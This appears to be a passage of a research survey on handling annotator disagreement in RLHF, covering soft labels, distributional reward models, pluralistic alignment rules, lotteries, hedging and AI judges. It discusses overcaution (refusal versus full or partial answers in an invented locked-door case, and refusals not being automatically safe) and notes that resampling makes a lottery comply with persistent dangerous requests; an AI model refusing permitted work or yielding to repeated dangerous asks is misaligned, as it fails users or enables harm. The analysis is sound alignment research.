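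Lower confidence would be harmless if it affected all pairs equally. A probability of 0.79 corresponds to a score gap of about 1.3 and a probability of 0.67 to about 0.7, and a developer could make up for the halved gap by doubling the weight of the scores in the last stage of training. But keeping the split was meant to make the reward model *less* sure about disputed pairs than about clear ones, and it didn't. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Chance is 0.5, and the Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458 with merged labels and 0.438 with all labels.

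This is the best evidence for the training claim on human labels. When the ordinary reward model was given the split in annotators' preferences, it became less decisive but no better at identifying where annotators disagreed. The cause seems to be the form of the reward model more than the labels. The model gives each reply a single score, which has to express both how good the reply is and how much people agree about it. Two replies with nearly equal scores might be equally acceptable to everyone, or half the annotators might strongly prefer one and half the other.

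Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each reply two numbers, an average score and a variance, and treated an annotator's opinion as a random draw from the resulting bell curve. The difference between the draws for two replies determines the predicted label: a tie if it is under 0.5, a slight preference from 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference above that. Training then matches the predicted proportions of these labels to the annotators' actual proportions. The results on MultiPref were:

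| Reward model | Accuracy | Detecting disputed pairs (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| One score, merged labels | 0.663 | 0.458 |
| One score, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 |
| Average and variance, earlier training method | 0.533 | 0.549 |
| Average and variance, matched to label proportions | 0.664 | 0.615 |

The last model is as accurate as the one trained on merged labels and can also detect some disagreement. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the full distribution of five-point ratings reached 0.648 on detection, with an accuracy of 0.659. Keeping the split in the labels therefore need not reduce accuracy if the reward model can represent it.

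It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the split itself. The successful model also learned from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier method ignored both and did much worse. An AUROC of 0.615 is also modest, since it means the model puts a disputed pair and a clear one in the wrong order almost four times in ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a model to find disputed items and treat them differently during training, but they experimented only with reward models and AI judges and didn't train an assistant this way.

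Results from text classifiers are also mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports a clear gain on enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. A classifier trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the implicit enthymemes, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority labels. Annotators dispute these cases most, and majority voting tends to label them as containing no enthymeme. The two classifiers also had different training objectives, so soft labels may not account for the whole gain. For sexism in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that soft labels had more effect on which annotators the predictions agreed with than on how closely they agreed overall. Neither soft labels nor a separate output for each annotator reliably identified the contested comments.

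### From better predictions to worse replies

A reward model is only a means to an end, and users never see its predictions. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) has the most worrying result on the replies themselves. The researchers trained a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, with DPO in three ways. The first used hard labels and the second used the soft-label penalty. The third, called GDPO, multiplies the score gap by a factor that depends on the split:

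$$L_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big((2p-1)\,\Delta\big)$$

On a dataset of everyday plans, such as how to go and see a film, many of the labels were intermediate. An AI judge compared the trained models' plans with plans by GPT-4. The model trained on hard labels won 66% of the comparisons, the soft-label model 36% and the GDPO model 72%. Against a weaker opponent, the hard-label model won 83%, the soft-label model 76% and the GDPO model 85%. On summaries and helpfulness, the hard-label and soft-label models performed almost equally well against GPT-4. But the soft-label model was, on average, the most accurate of the three at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer.

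A model can thus learn preferences more accurately and still write worse. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between learning preferences and writing. Soft-label training fits the model to the proportions in the labels, so if the labels show a mild preference for one plan, the model learns only a mild preference. If the starting model was much more likely to write the other plan, that may not be enough to change which plan is most likely, and in these tests the model always wrote its most likely output.

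The small initial gradient on contested pairs can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO has it too. At a gap of zero, the GDPO loss has a slope of $-(2p-1)/2 = 0.5 - p$, the same as for a soft label. But GDPO keeps widening the gap in the majority's favor instead of settling at a fixed value, though it does so more slowly when the majority is small. GDPO also worked best with a larger overall multiplier than hard-label DPO, which restores some of the gradient on clear pairs.

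GDPO therefore gives a pair less weight when 40% disagree, but still trains the model toward the majority's choice. That suits the data in this experiment, where a language model supplied the labels. A label of 60% meant that one judge was 60% sure a plan was better, and a judge that is 60% sure should choose the likelier option. When 60% of people prefer one option and 40% prefer the other, the goal may be to match those proportions, which a win rate from a single judge can't measure. The experiment shows that soft labels can weaken training toward one best answer and that weighting can fix this, but it doesn't show which method better represents a divided population.

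Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, report an apparently opposite result with human raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender on several scales, including a five-point toxicity scale. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 replies, about three per reply, and raters disagreed on roughly 85% of them. Ali and colleagues handled the disagreement in five ways, used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each resulting version of the data, and had GPT-4o-mini score the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1.

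| Treatment of disagreement | Labels available | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | roughly 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity about 53% more than majority voting and that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. But they didn't equalize the amount of data. The version with every rating had about three times as many labels as the majority version, and the unanimous version had very few (260, derived from the overall rate of disagreement). The difference in data alone could account for both the best and the worst result.

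The middle three rows make a fairer comparison, because they start from the same replies and give each reply one label. Averaging clearly did better than majority voting, but an average is also a merged label that loses the disagreement, since ratings of 1, 1 and 4 become a 2. Majority voting is a particularly poor way to merge three ratings on a five-point scale, because the raters will often choose three different points and the method then breaks the tie at random. This may be why it did hardly better than taking one person's rating. The comparison supports merging ratings in a way that uses the whole scale. It offers little evidence for preserving the disagreement, since keeping every rating performed about as well as averaging.

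A lower toxicity score also doesn't show that a model reflects the range of raters' views. In the same study, men rated identical replies as less toxic than women did, with odds about 18% lower. A model that avoided everything the strictest raters disliked would get a very low toxicity score without reflecting anyone else's threshold. The results do count against training only on items that all raters agree about, at least in a dataset where this removes 85% of the items.

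### What the shares leave out

You can't tell from even exact shares which opinions go together. Suppose people split 50/50 over a pair of replies about a car ban, and also over a pair about a smoking ban in parks. If the same half of the population supports both bans, 50% of people take the "pro" side on both questions, and two perspectives cover everybody. If the two opinions are unrelated, 25% take the "pro" side on both, and there are four camps of equal size. If the supporters of one ban are exactly the opponents of the other, nobody takes the "pro" side on both. All three populations produce identical labels, but a developer who wanted to offer users a few perspectives to choose from would need to know which population the labels came from.

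A position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, titled simply *Position* before its colon, makes the general argument. When groups hold conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons cannot reveal both how large the groups are and what each one wants. The reason is visible in a single equation. If a fraction $w$ of people belong to one group, of whom a share $a$ prefer a reply, and $b$ is the share in the other group, the pooled share is

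$$p = w\,a + (1-w)\,b$$

More data makes $p$ more precise, but many combinations of $w$, $a$ and $b$ still fit. The paper simulates two groups designed to have opposed preferences over five attributes of a reply. The pooled reward model learned to treat all five attributes as nearly irrelevant. Its squared error was 0.008 on the pooled shares but 0.06 to 0.07 on each group's own preferences. A developer who checked only the pooled error would think the model was excellent. The problem shrinks as the groups become more alike, and with no difference between them the two errors were almost equal.

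The paper proposes that researchers working on pluralistic alignment report the make-up of the subgroups, the results within each one, the size of the gap between pooled and group-level knowledge, and how much the conclusions depend on the assumed mixture of groups. They can report the first two only if someone recorded who gave each label.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) take the average satisfaction of all types of user as the goal for a single assistant. They prove that anonymous labels can't reveal even how replies rank by this average, which extends an earlier result by Siththaranjan and colleagues to a wide class of assumptions about how people choose. Anonymous labels also can't reveal how much people differ in the strength of their preferences, at least to standard estimation methods, but just two judgments by the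 same person can.

A pair can split 50/50 because half the population always prefers A and half always prefers B, or because everybody is indifferent and flips a coin. A random person asked twice would choose A both times with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The excess over $p^2$, where $p$ is the overall probability of choosing A, measures how much people's preferences differ. It is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, because a model can learn these joint probabilities from people who each judge two different pairs. Shirali and colleagues use the estimate to correct DPO's penalty. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favored a compromise that gave less average satisfaction than the options on either side, and the corrected version favored the better options.

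Linking judgments in this way needs no extra annotation. According to Zhang and colleagues, 189 people annotated MultiPref, averaging 225 examples each. A dataset like that already contains many linked judgments if it stores an anonymous number for each annotator, but the links can't be recovered if it stores only shares.

With richer data, Shirali and colleagues reach a result that seems at first to vindicate the objection. Suppose one person of every type judges every pair, and each person follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula. Let $\Delta_u$ be the gap in satisfaction between replies A and B for type $u$. The chance that everybody picks A is the product of the individual chances, and the same goes for B, so

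$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

The exponent is the number of types times the average gap, which is what the developer wants to know. A version of DPO that trains only on unanimous pairs therefore learns the right target. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that reliably finds the target must discard every pair with any disagreement.

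Training only on unanimous labels can mean discarding most pairs. If two types choose A 90% of the time and a third chooses it 20% of the time, all three agree only 17% of the time. In an experiment with three simulated types, who liked long, short and medium-length text, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But the researchers redrew the three simulated opinions on each pair until they agreed, so no pair was lost. Human annotators with settled views might never agree, even if asked repeatedly.

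Majority labels don't recover the average either, so the theorem is not an argument for them. It also covers only methods that skip the reward model. Shirali and colleagues point out that a developer can train a separate reward model for each type of annotator, average their scores, and relabel the data with the averages before training a single assistant. This method uses the disputed items as well as the unanimous ones, but it requires more training, storage for several reward models, and enough information about the annotators to sort them into types.

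## Choosing one answer by a rule or by lot

Some decisions allow only one outcome, however accurately a reward model records a split. An assistant complies with a request or refuses, a moderation system removes a post or leaves it up, and an agent working in somebody's inbox sends the email or doesn't. The agent can sometimes ask the user first, but it must eventually do one or the other. The output claim is strongest for these decisions, but a developer can still use the split by writing a rule that takes it as input and returns one outcome.

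### Five rules and a locked door

| Rule | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Each person's choice between options | The option that most people prefer to every alternative |
| Highest average | Each person's satisfaction with each option | The option with the highest average satisfaction |
| Best for the worst-off | Each group's satisfaction with each option | The option whose least satisfied group does best |
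| Low quantile | A predicted spread of scores for each option | The option with the best score near the bottom of its spread |
| Chosen panel | Labels from known individuals and a list of who should sit on the panel | The panel's predicted verdict |

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door without the key and doesn't say whose door it is. The assistant can give full instructions, give a partial answer that explains how the lock works but not how to defeat it, or refuse. A hundred annotators in three groups rate each option from 0 to 10. All the numbers are invented.

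| Option | Permissive (55 people) | Moderate (30) | Strict (15) | Average | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Partial answer | 7 | 9 | 1 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Refusal | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.6 | 4 |

Majority rule selects full instructions, because 55 people prefer them to either alternative. The partial answer has the highest average rating, since the permissive group rates it only one point lower than full instructions and the moderate group rates it six points higher. The worst-off rule selects refusal, the only option that every group rates at least 4.

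Pairwise labels are enough for the majority vote. The other two rules depend on how satisfied people are, which pairwise labels measure poorly. The worst-off rule also depends on which group each person belongs to.

A few people with very strong feelings can also produce a high average. This helps in the college-admissions example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, where averaging keeps the information about Pell Grants because low-income students gain so much from it, even though most users would drop it. But the researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the rating scale had no ceiling and a refusal were worth 40 points to the strict group, those fifteen people would decide the locked-door case by themselves.

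### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned the worst-off rule into a training method. The method first sorts annotators into groups without demographic information. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators' labels, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of the assistant's training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the assistant to score higher on that group's reward model. The method requires labels linked to individual annotators.

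The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B, and three pairs of groups with different tastes, all simulated by GPT-4. When one pair was evenly balanced, a single reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than chance. The researchers then trained assistants and had GPT-4 compare their replies to 50 prompts with the original model's, judging by each group's tastes. The table gives the win rates in percent, with the majority (or would-be majority) group first.

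| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups at 10 to 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| One reward model, even groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Worst-off group | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

The worst-off method did better for the minority in every pair, without doing worse for the majority. But Chakraborty and colleagues learned the method's reward models from an even mix of users, so the fairest comparison is the middle row, where the gains are mostly two or three points. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points.

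The result is also suspicious because one assistant could please both groups more than the original model did, which means their wishes can't have been flatly opposed. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. One review can satisfy both groups, which isn't possible when one group wants the assistant to explain the lock and the other wants it to refuse.

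The worst-off rule also compares scores between groups, which preference labels don't support. Adding 5 points to all the strict group's scores changes none of a Bradley–Terry model's predictions. But in the locked-door case it raises those scores to 5, 6 and 11, and the rule then picks the partial answer instead of refusal. Choosing the highest average gives the same answer before and after the shift, because all three averages rise equally.

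One fix is to measure how much each group loses compared with its own favorite option. Xu and colleagues suggest evaluating models with a similar quantity called minority regret, which is how much less satisfied a minority is than it would be with a model trained for it. In the locked-door case, the largest loss to any group is 6 points under full instructions, 5 under the partial answer and 4 under refusal. These losses don't depend on where each group's scale begins.

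*MaxMin-RLHF* protects small groups as much as large ones. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining models trained for different preferences, shows that the worst-off objective amounts to a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights set to make that average as low as possible. The weights don't depend on group size, so if the sorting step puts one eccentric annotator in a separate group, that person can outweigh everyone else.

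### Low quantiles and chosen panels

A developer who worries about rare but serious harm can rank replies by how poorly they might be rated. The distributional reward models of Siththaranjan and colleagues predict a spread of scores for each reply, and the cautious version ranks replies by the 1% quantile of that spread. The choice of quantile determines how large a minority must be before its objections count. With the invented ratings, the 1% quantile leads to refusal, the 20% quantile to the partial answer, and the median to full instructions.

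In the jailbreak test, the ordinary model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A distributional model trained on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness labels did so 32.1% of the time without the cautious ranking. Ranking by the bottom 1% cut that rate to 13.4%, while the model's accuracy on harmless requests stayed at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's. The improvement came from the decision rule, not from the richer reward model alone. The researchers tested only how the reward models ranked answers and didn't train an assistant with them.

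Low quantiles suit decisions where wrongly complying is much worse than wrongly refusing. For the car ban, ranking replies by a low quantile would penalize any reply that a few people strongly dislike, whatever its merits.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose judgment counts. The developer describes a panel, such as six women and six men. The system fills the seats with randomly drawn annotators who fit the description, and a model trained on every annotator's labels predicts how each member would vote. The system repeats the draw 100 times, then returns the median panel's verdict and reports how many of the panels agreed.

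For the locked door, a panel with four seats for each group would choose the partial answer, because eight of its twelve members prefer it to either alternative. Moving three seats from the other groups to the permissive group would change the verdict to full instructions. The system can search for the smallest such change, which shows a developer how much the outcome depends on who sits on the panel.

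Gordon and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, using a dataset of 107,620 comments with five ratings each. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed panels, of which sixteen were usable. The share of non-White members in these panels was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and on average the panels' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Comments whose verdicts changed tended to be more disputed. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. The study shows that the choice of panel matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, since the panels and the classifier differ on what counts as correct.

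Demographic seats also give a developer less control than they appear to. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the standard classifier's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 on average. The error fell to 0.81 for a model given only annotators' demographic groups, and to 0.61 for one also given their individual identities. Most of the improvement came from accounting for differences between people in the same demographic groups.

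Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could stack a panel, and that a platform could use one to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing the panel's make-up and insist that the organization stays responsible for what its classifier does.

### Choosing by lot

A system can also pick a reply at random, with odds that match the population. This is distributional pluralism, and Wu and Bodhwani write its target as

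$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) \approx P_{\text{people}}(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a question and $y$ an answer. It suits researchers who use a model to simulate a population. If they put the same survey question to a model a thousand times, they want the public's spread of answers, and a model that always gave the majority's answer would make the public look unanimous.

An individual user gets only one draw. If the odds in the locked-door case followed people's first choices, 55% of users would get full instructions, 30% a partial answer and 15% a refusal, even if they all typed the same words for the same reason. A user who got the refusal could fairly call it arbitrary, since nothing about the user or the request would explain it. As Wu and Bodhwani put it, population-level calibration doesn't guarantee an appropriate response for any particular user.

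Users can also ask again, and if each request gets a fresh draw, someone who asks three times has a 91% chance of getting full instructions at least once. For dangerous requests, a lottery is therefore close to a policy of complying with anyone who keeps asking.

A lottery still has the advantage of giving every group what it wants some of the time, while majority rule never gives the strict group what it wants, however often the question comes up. Chance can also produce a better result under the worst-off rule. Refusing three times in four and otherwise giving the partial answer raises the lowest group's average satisfaction from 4 to 4.75. This argument is strongest for low-stakes choices that a system makes many times, such as which style of story to write.

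Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), show how to build such a lottery from split labels without knowing who gave them. They train several reward models, give each a weight, and let each cast a vote on every pair of replies. The collection is "pairwise calibrated" if the weighted share of votes for a reply matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Formally, its error is at most $\varepsilon$ when

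$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{p}(A \succ B) - p(A \succ B)\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the reward models' share, $p$ is the annotators' share, and the average runs over prompts and pairs of replies. For the car ban, two reward models are enough. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the replies A, B, C, while the other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them B, C, A. The developer then trains an assistant on each reward model and draws one of the assistants for each request, so 60% of users get the case for a ban and 40% get the balanced reply.

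Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a collection with error $\varepsilon$ needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ reward models, however many annotators there are. In practice, they add reward models one at a time, training each on the error that the previous ones left. They built collections of eight this way, using Llama-3-8B on four datasets that ranged from 3,217 to 263,256 pairs of replies. In many cases, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single one on new prompts.

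That comparison assumes that a single reward model always picks the majority's choice, which gives a squared error of 0.16 on a 60/40 pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% and have no error on that pair. The advantage of the collection is that its split can be preserved through the last stage of training. Halpern and colleagues had the reward models rank sample replies and found that the rankings differed considerably, but they didn't train the assistants to test whether the split is preserved.

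A lottery could also give some users an assistant with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can drop outlying reward models with limited loss of calibration, but their definition of an outlier is loose. A reward model counts as one only if it disagrees with a random annotator more than twice as often as the best model does. On MultiPref the average majority is 63%, so even the best model disagrees at least 37% of the time, and an outlier would have to disagree more than 74% of the time.

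Matching every pairwise split doesn't ensure that users get replies in the right proportions either. In the earlier example of two cities with identical pairwise splits, a developer could calibrate a lottery for the first city, where the balanced reply is everybody's second choice, and end up with the second city's rankings. Half the users would then get the balanced reply, although it is nobody's first choice. Halpern and colleagues recognize this limit, and they caution that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than mirroring the population. Because their method trains a separate assistant for each reward model, it answers the fragmentation objection only for a company willing to run several models behind one interface.

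Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained one small model, Llama-3.2 1B, to do the job alone. The model learned from multiple-choice questions in US opinion surveys, with the share of respondents who gave each answer as the target. Jo measured the distance between the model's answers and the public's by how much probability would have to move to make them match, weighted by how far it would move along the scale of answers. On new questions, the average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterward. Making the original model's choices more random, by the same amount for every question, reduced it to 0.17. In another experiment, training on one topic nearly always improved the match on others, most of all when the topics were related, such as politics and trust in institutions.

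It is less clear that this changes what an assistant writes. The model had learned to pick answer letters in roughly the public's proportions. But when Jo asked it open questions, including its thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare, Jo saw no discernible difference from the original model in 100 replies to each question.

Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show that polls 100 people on questions such as what people read besides books. Here the model had to write its own answers. The mismatch on new questions fell by 0.07 but was still 0.67, where 1 means no overlap with people's answers. The model also got worse at creative writing, cutting off about a third of its short stories early and consistently leaving out the punchlines of its jokes. Training on answers of a few words may have taught the model to stop early, so this decline isn't strong evidence that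 matching a distribution is harmful in itself.

### What annotators are there to do

None of these rules fits every decision, partly because a 60/40 split can mean different things. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review, supply evidence about something, or hold authority to decide on the public's behalf. Evidence can concern either facts or a community's views, which makes four cases:

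| Role | Coyne's example | What a split means | Fitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Some annotators misjudged what the designers want | Usually majority, and the designers may overrule it |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | Some annotators are mistaken | Majority is defensible |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | The community is divided | Keep the share |
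| Authority | Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | The public's representatives disagree | Depends on what is fair, with majority as the starting point |

The case for majority rule on factual questions rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. For a specialized question, the developer therefore needs better annotators and not just more of them.

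When the annotators are evidence of a community's views, a model should learn what share of them hold each view, but that share doesn't determine how the model should act. A developer who knows that 30% of people find a word offensive still has to decide whether 30% is enough to withhold it. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it in pluralistic alignment generally.

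Authority is the hardest role to establish. Coyne argues that annotators can have it only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments. A convenience sample of crowd workers meets neither condition, so preserving their 60/40 split does not give it democratic authority.

Coyne classes jury learning under authority because it concerns who decides, but also holds that authority and extension can't be combined, since selecting annotators for their agreement with the designers destroys the independence that authority requires. A developer who adjusts a panel until its verdicts look right does much the same thing. A representative process for choosing the seats would make the claim to authority more convincing.

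Coyne's framework also explains some of the disagreement in existing data. OpenAI once told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves it unclear whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own values. Coyne calls the resulting mixture of labels "fragmentation", which is different from the fragmentation objection. No rule for combining the labels can fix this afterward, because the annotators were answering different questions. Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for separate qualities, but admits that somebody must still decide how to weigh the results.

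### One decision with a recorded dissent

Xu and colleagues use their example of the court to propose that, when a single decision is unavoidable, a system should issue it and document the views that lost. Courts record dissents for accountability and because later judges may draw on them.

Jury learning already comes close to this, since it outputs each predicted vote alongside the verdict. A social media company could attach this record when it removes a post, so that a moderator hearing an appeal could see whether the panel split seven to five or was unanimous. In the locked door example, the developer could use the record to find every request where a sizable minority wanted a different response, and reconsider those requests if the policy changed.

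The person who receives the decision may gain less. Someone whose request the assistant refuses is no better off for learning that 55% of annotators would have granted it. A distributional label also contains only a count, without the reasons a judicial dissent gives. A language model could write plausible reasons for the losing side, but they might not be the ones the annotators had. To record a real dissent, a developer has to collect annotators' reasons along with their choices, which makes every label more expensive.

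## Hedging and asking the user to clarify

An assistant that answers in prose doesn't have to commit itself to one side, as a moderation system does. It can soften a claim, decline to take a side, or ask the user a question. People often call all of these hedging, but they suit different situations:

| Behavior | On the car ban | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Softening a claim | "A ban would probably reduce traffic in the center." | Doubt about a fact |
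| Declining to take a side | "I won't recommend for or against a ban." | Disagreement about priorities |
| Asking a question | "Do you want the case for one side or an overview?" | A request with several readings |

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines hedging language narrowly, as words that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly". The presence or absence of these words does not determine whether a reply takes a side. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a test of six deployed assistants, therefore records separately whether an assistant answers and what position it takes. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, recommends asking clarifying questions when an assistant might misread the user's goal. When the assistant understands the task but might get something wrong, the advice includes expressing uncertainty.

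### Doubt and disagreement

Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators think the car ban would halve traffic in the center, and 60 out of 100 think the city should adopt it. Both questions produce the same 60/40 label. One side is wrong about the traffic, and a traffic count could eventually show which, so "probably" is a fair summary of that label if the annotators know something about traffic. But people can disagree about whether to adopt the ban without anyone being mistaken. Saying "The city should probably ban cars" would treat the share of annotators who favor the ban as the probability that they are right.

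More labels don't fully solve this. Linked judgments can distinguish people who are each unsure from people who are firmly divided, but firmly divided people may still be disagreeing about a fact, so a developer also has to look at what the question is about.

The car ban involves both facts and priorities, which makes it easy to hedge badly:

> "A ban is probably a good idea, although it could have some drawbacks and some people might disagree."

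Here "probably" could refer to the ban's effects, its merits or the number of its supporters. The reply names no drawbacks and leans toward the ban without giving a reason. A better hedge attaches each doubt to a particular claim:

> "A ban would almost certainly reduce traffic in the center. Its effect on shops is harder to predict and depends on how customers travel now. People who agree on the facts still disagree about whether quieter streets are worth the inconvenience to drivers, because they have different priorities."

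This reply takes no side on the priorities but is definite where it can be. Refusing to discuss the ban at all would be worse. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic warns against treating unhelpful replies as automatically safe, and lists failing to offer perspectives on an issue among their drawbacks.

### What a spread of scores can trigger

The spread of scores that a distributional reward model predicts could tell an assistant when to hold back. Zhang and colleagues flag a pair of replies as disputed when this quantity is low:

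$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

Here $\mu$ is a reply's average predicted score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its scores, and $\lambda$ is a weight the researchers tune. If the averages differ by 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the result is 0.8 when both standard deviations are 0.2 and −0.5 when both are 1.5. An assistant could draft several replies, answer plainly when the result is high, and hedge or ask the user to clarify when it is low. Zhang and colleagues' models often rank a clear pair as more disputed than a contested one, so this trigger would misfire frequently.

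A low figure also doesn't show which way of holding back is appropriate. For a question, the test is whether the user's answer would help. One HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server", meaning a kind of database program. One reply described the server's qualities in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Suppose 60% of users want the command prompt and 40% want the description, and that they give 9 points to the reply they wanted and 3 to the other. The better guess earns an average of 6.6 points. Asking first earns 9, so the question is worthwhile if the delay and irritation cost users less than 2.4 points. In general, an assistant should ask when

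$$\sum_a P(a)\,\max_y \bar{r}(y \mid a) - \max_y \bar{r}(y) > c$$

where $a$ is an answer the user might give, $\bar{r}(y \mid a)$ is the average score of reply $y$ among users who would give that answer, $\bar{r}(y)$ is its average among all users, and $c$ is the cost of asking.

Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth of the disputed examples that Zhang and colleagues studied. In these cases, annotators may disagree about what the user meant, which the user already knows. The output claim is weak here because the model can ask the user instead of acting on the split. Users also know how long an answer they want, but asking about length before every reply would rarely be worth the bother. A short answer with an offer to expand it is usually enough.

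However, the formula needs a limit, because on the car ban it would favor asking users which side they are on and then agreeing with them. Asking whether they are preparing for a debate or deciding how to vote avoids that problem. If opinion is still divided once the purpose is clear, the assistant can decline to take a side. Whether to soften a claim depends on how sure the model is of its facts, which the spread of annotators' scores doesn't measure.

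### AI judges that prefer an answer

Training can remove these behaviors if whatever scores the replies dislikes them. Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and Zhang and colleagues tested how one common judging prompt handles disagreement. The judge could declare a tie. The table shows how often it picked a winner instead:

| What the annotators thought | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
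|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better reply | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about contested pairs as about pairs people agreed on. It was able to use the tie option, since it picked fewer winners when people saw little difference between the replies. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive about contested pairs in general, but not about strongly contested ones.

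The judge also scored replies to unclear requests higher when they covered several readings (an average of 8.48 out of 10) than when they asked for clarification (6.94). Some of the gap may reflect the quality of those particular replies, and a judge that is given only the first reply can't take into account what a clarifying question leads to. The pattern was similar on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive and found six unclear requests where one of the competing models had asked for clarification. The judge marked that model down in five of the six.

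Training on such scores can quickly reduce how often a model asks questions. Suppose a starting model asks a question half the time and covers several readings the other half, and the judge's scores serve directly as the reward. Under the formula for the end point of RLHF, a gap of 1.54 points with $\beta = 1$ reduces the share of questions to 18%. With $\beta = 1/3$, the share falls to 1%. Developers who use judges only to choose which finished model to release also select against questions, but more slowly, with each release.

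Softened claims face a similar penalty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the effect of adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without the added doubt but only 47.8% with it. Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges judged the answers by whether they were correct. These are old models, and the result suggests that the problem shrinks as judges improve. But *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared hedged and confident answers to job-interview questions and found a wider gap in the larger model. Llama-3.3-70B gave the hedged answers 2.44 and the confident ones 3.74, while Llama-3.1-8B gave them 2.25 and 2.80.

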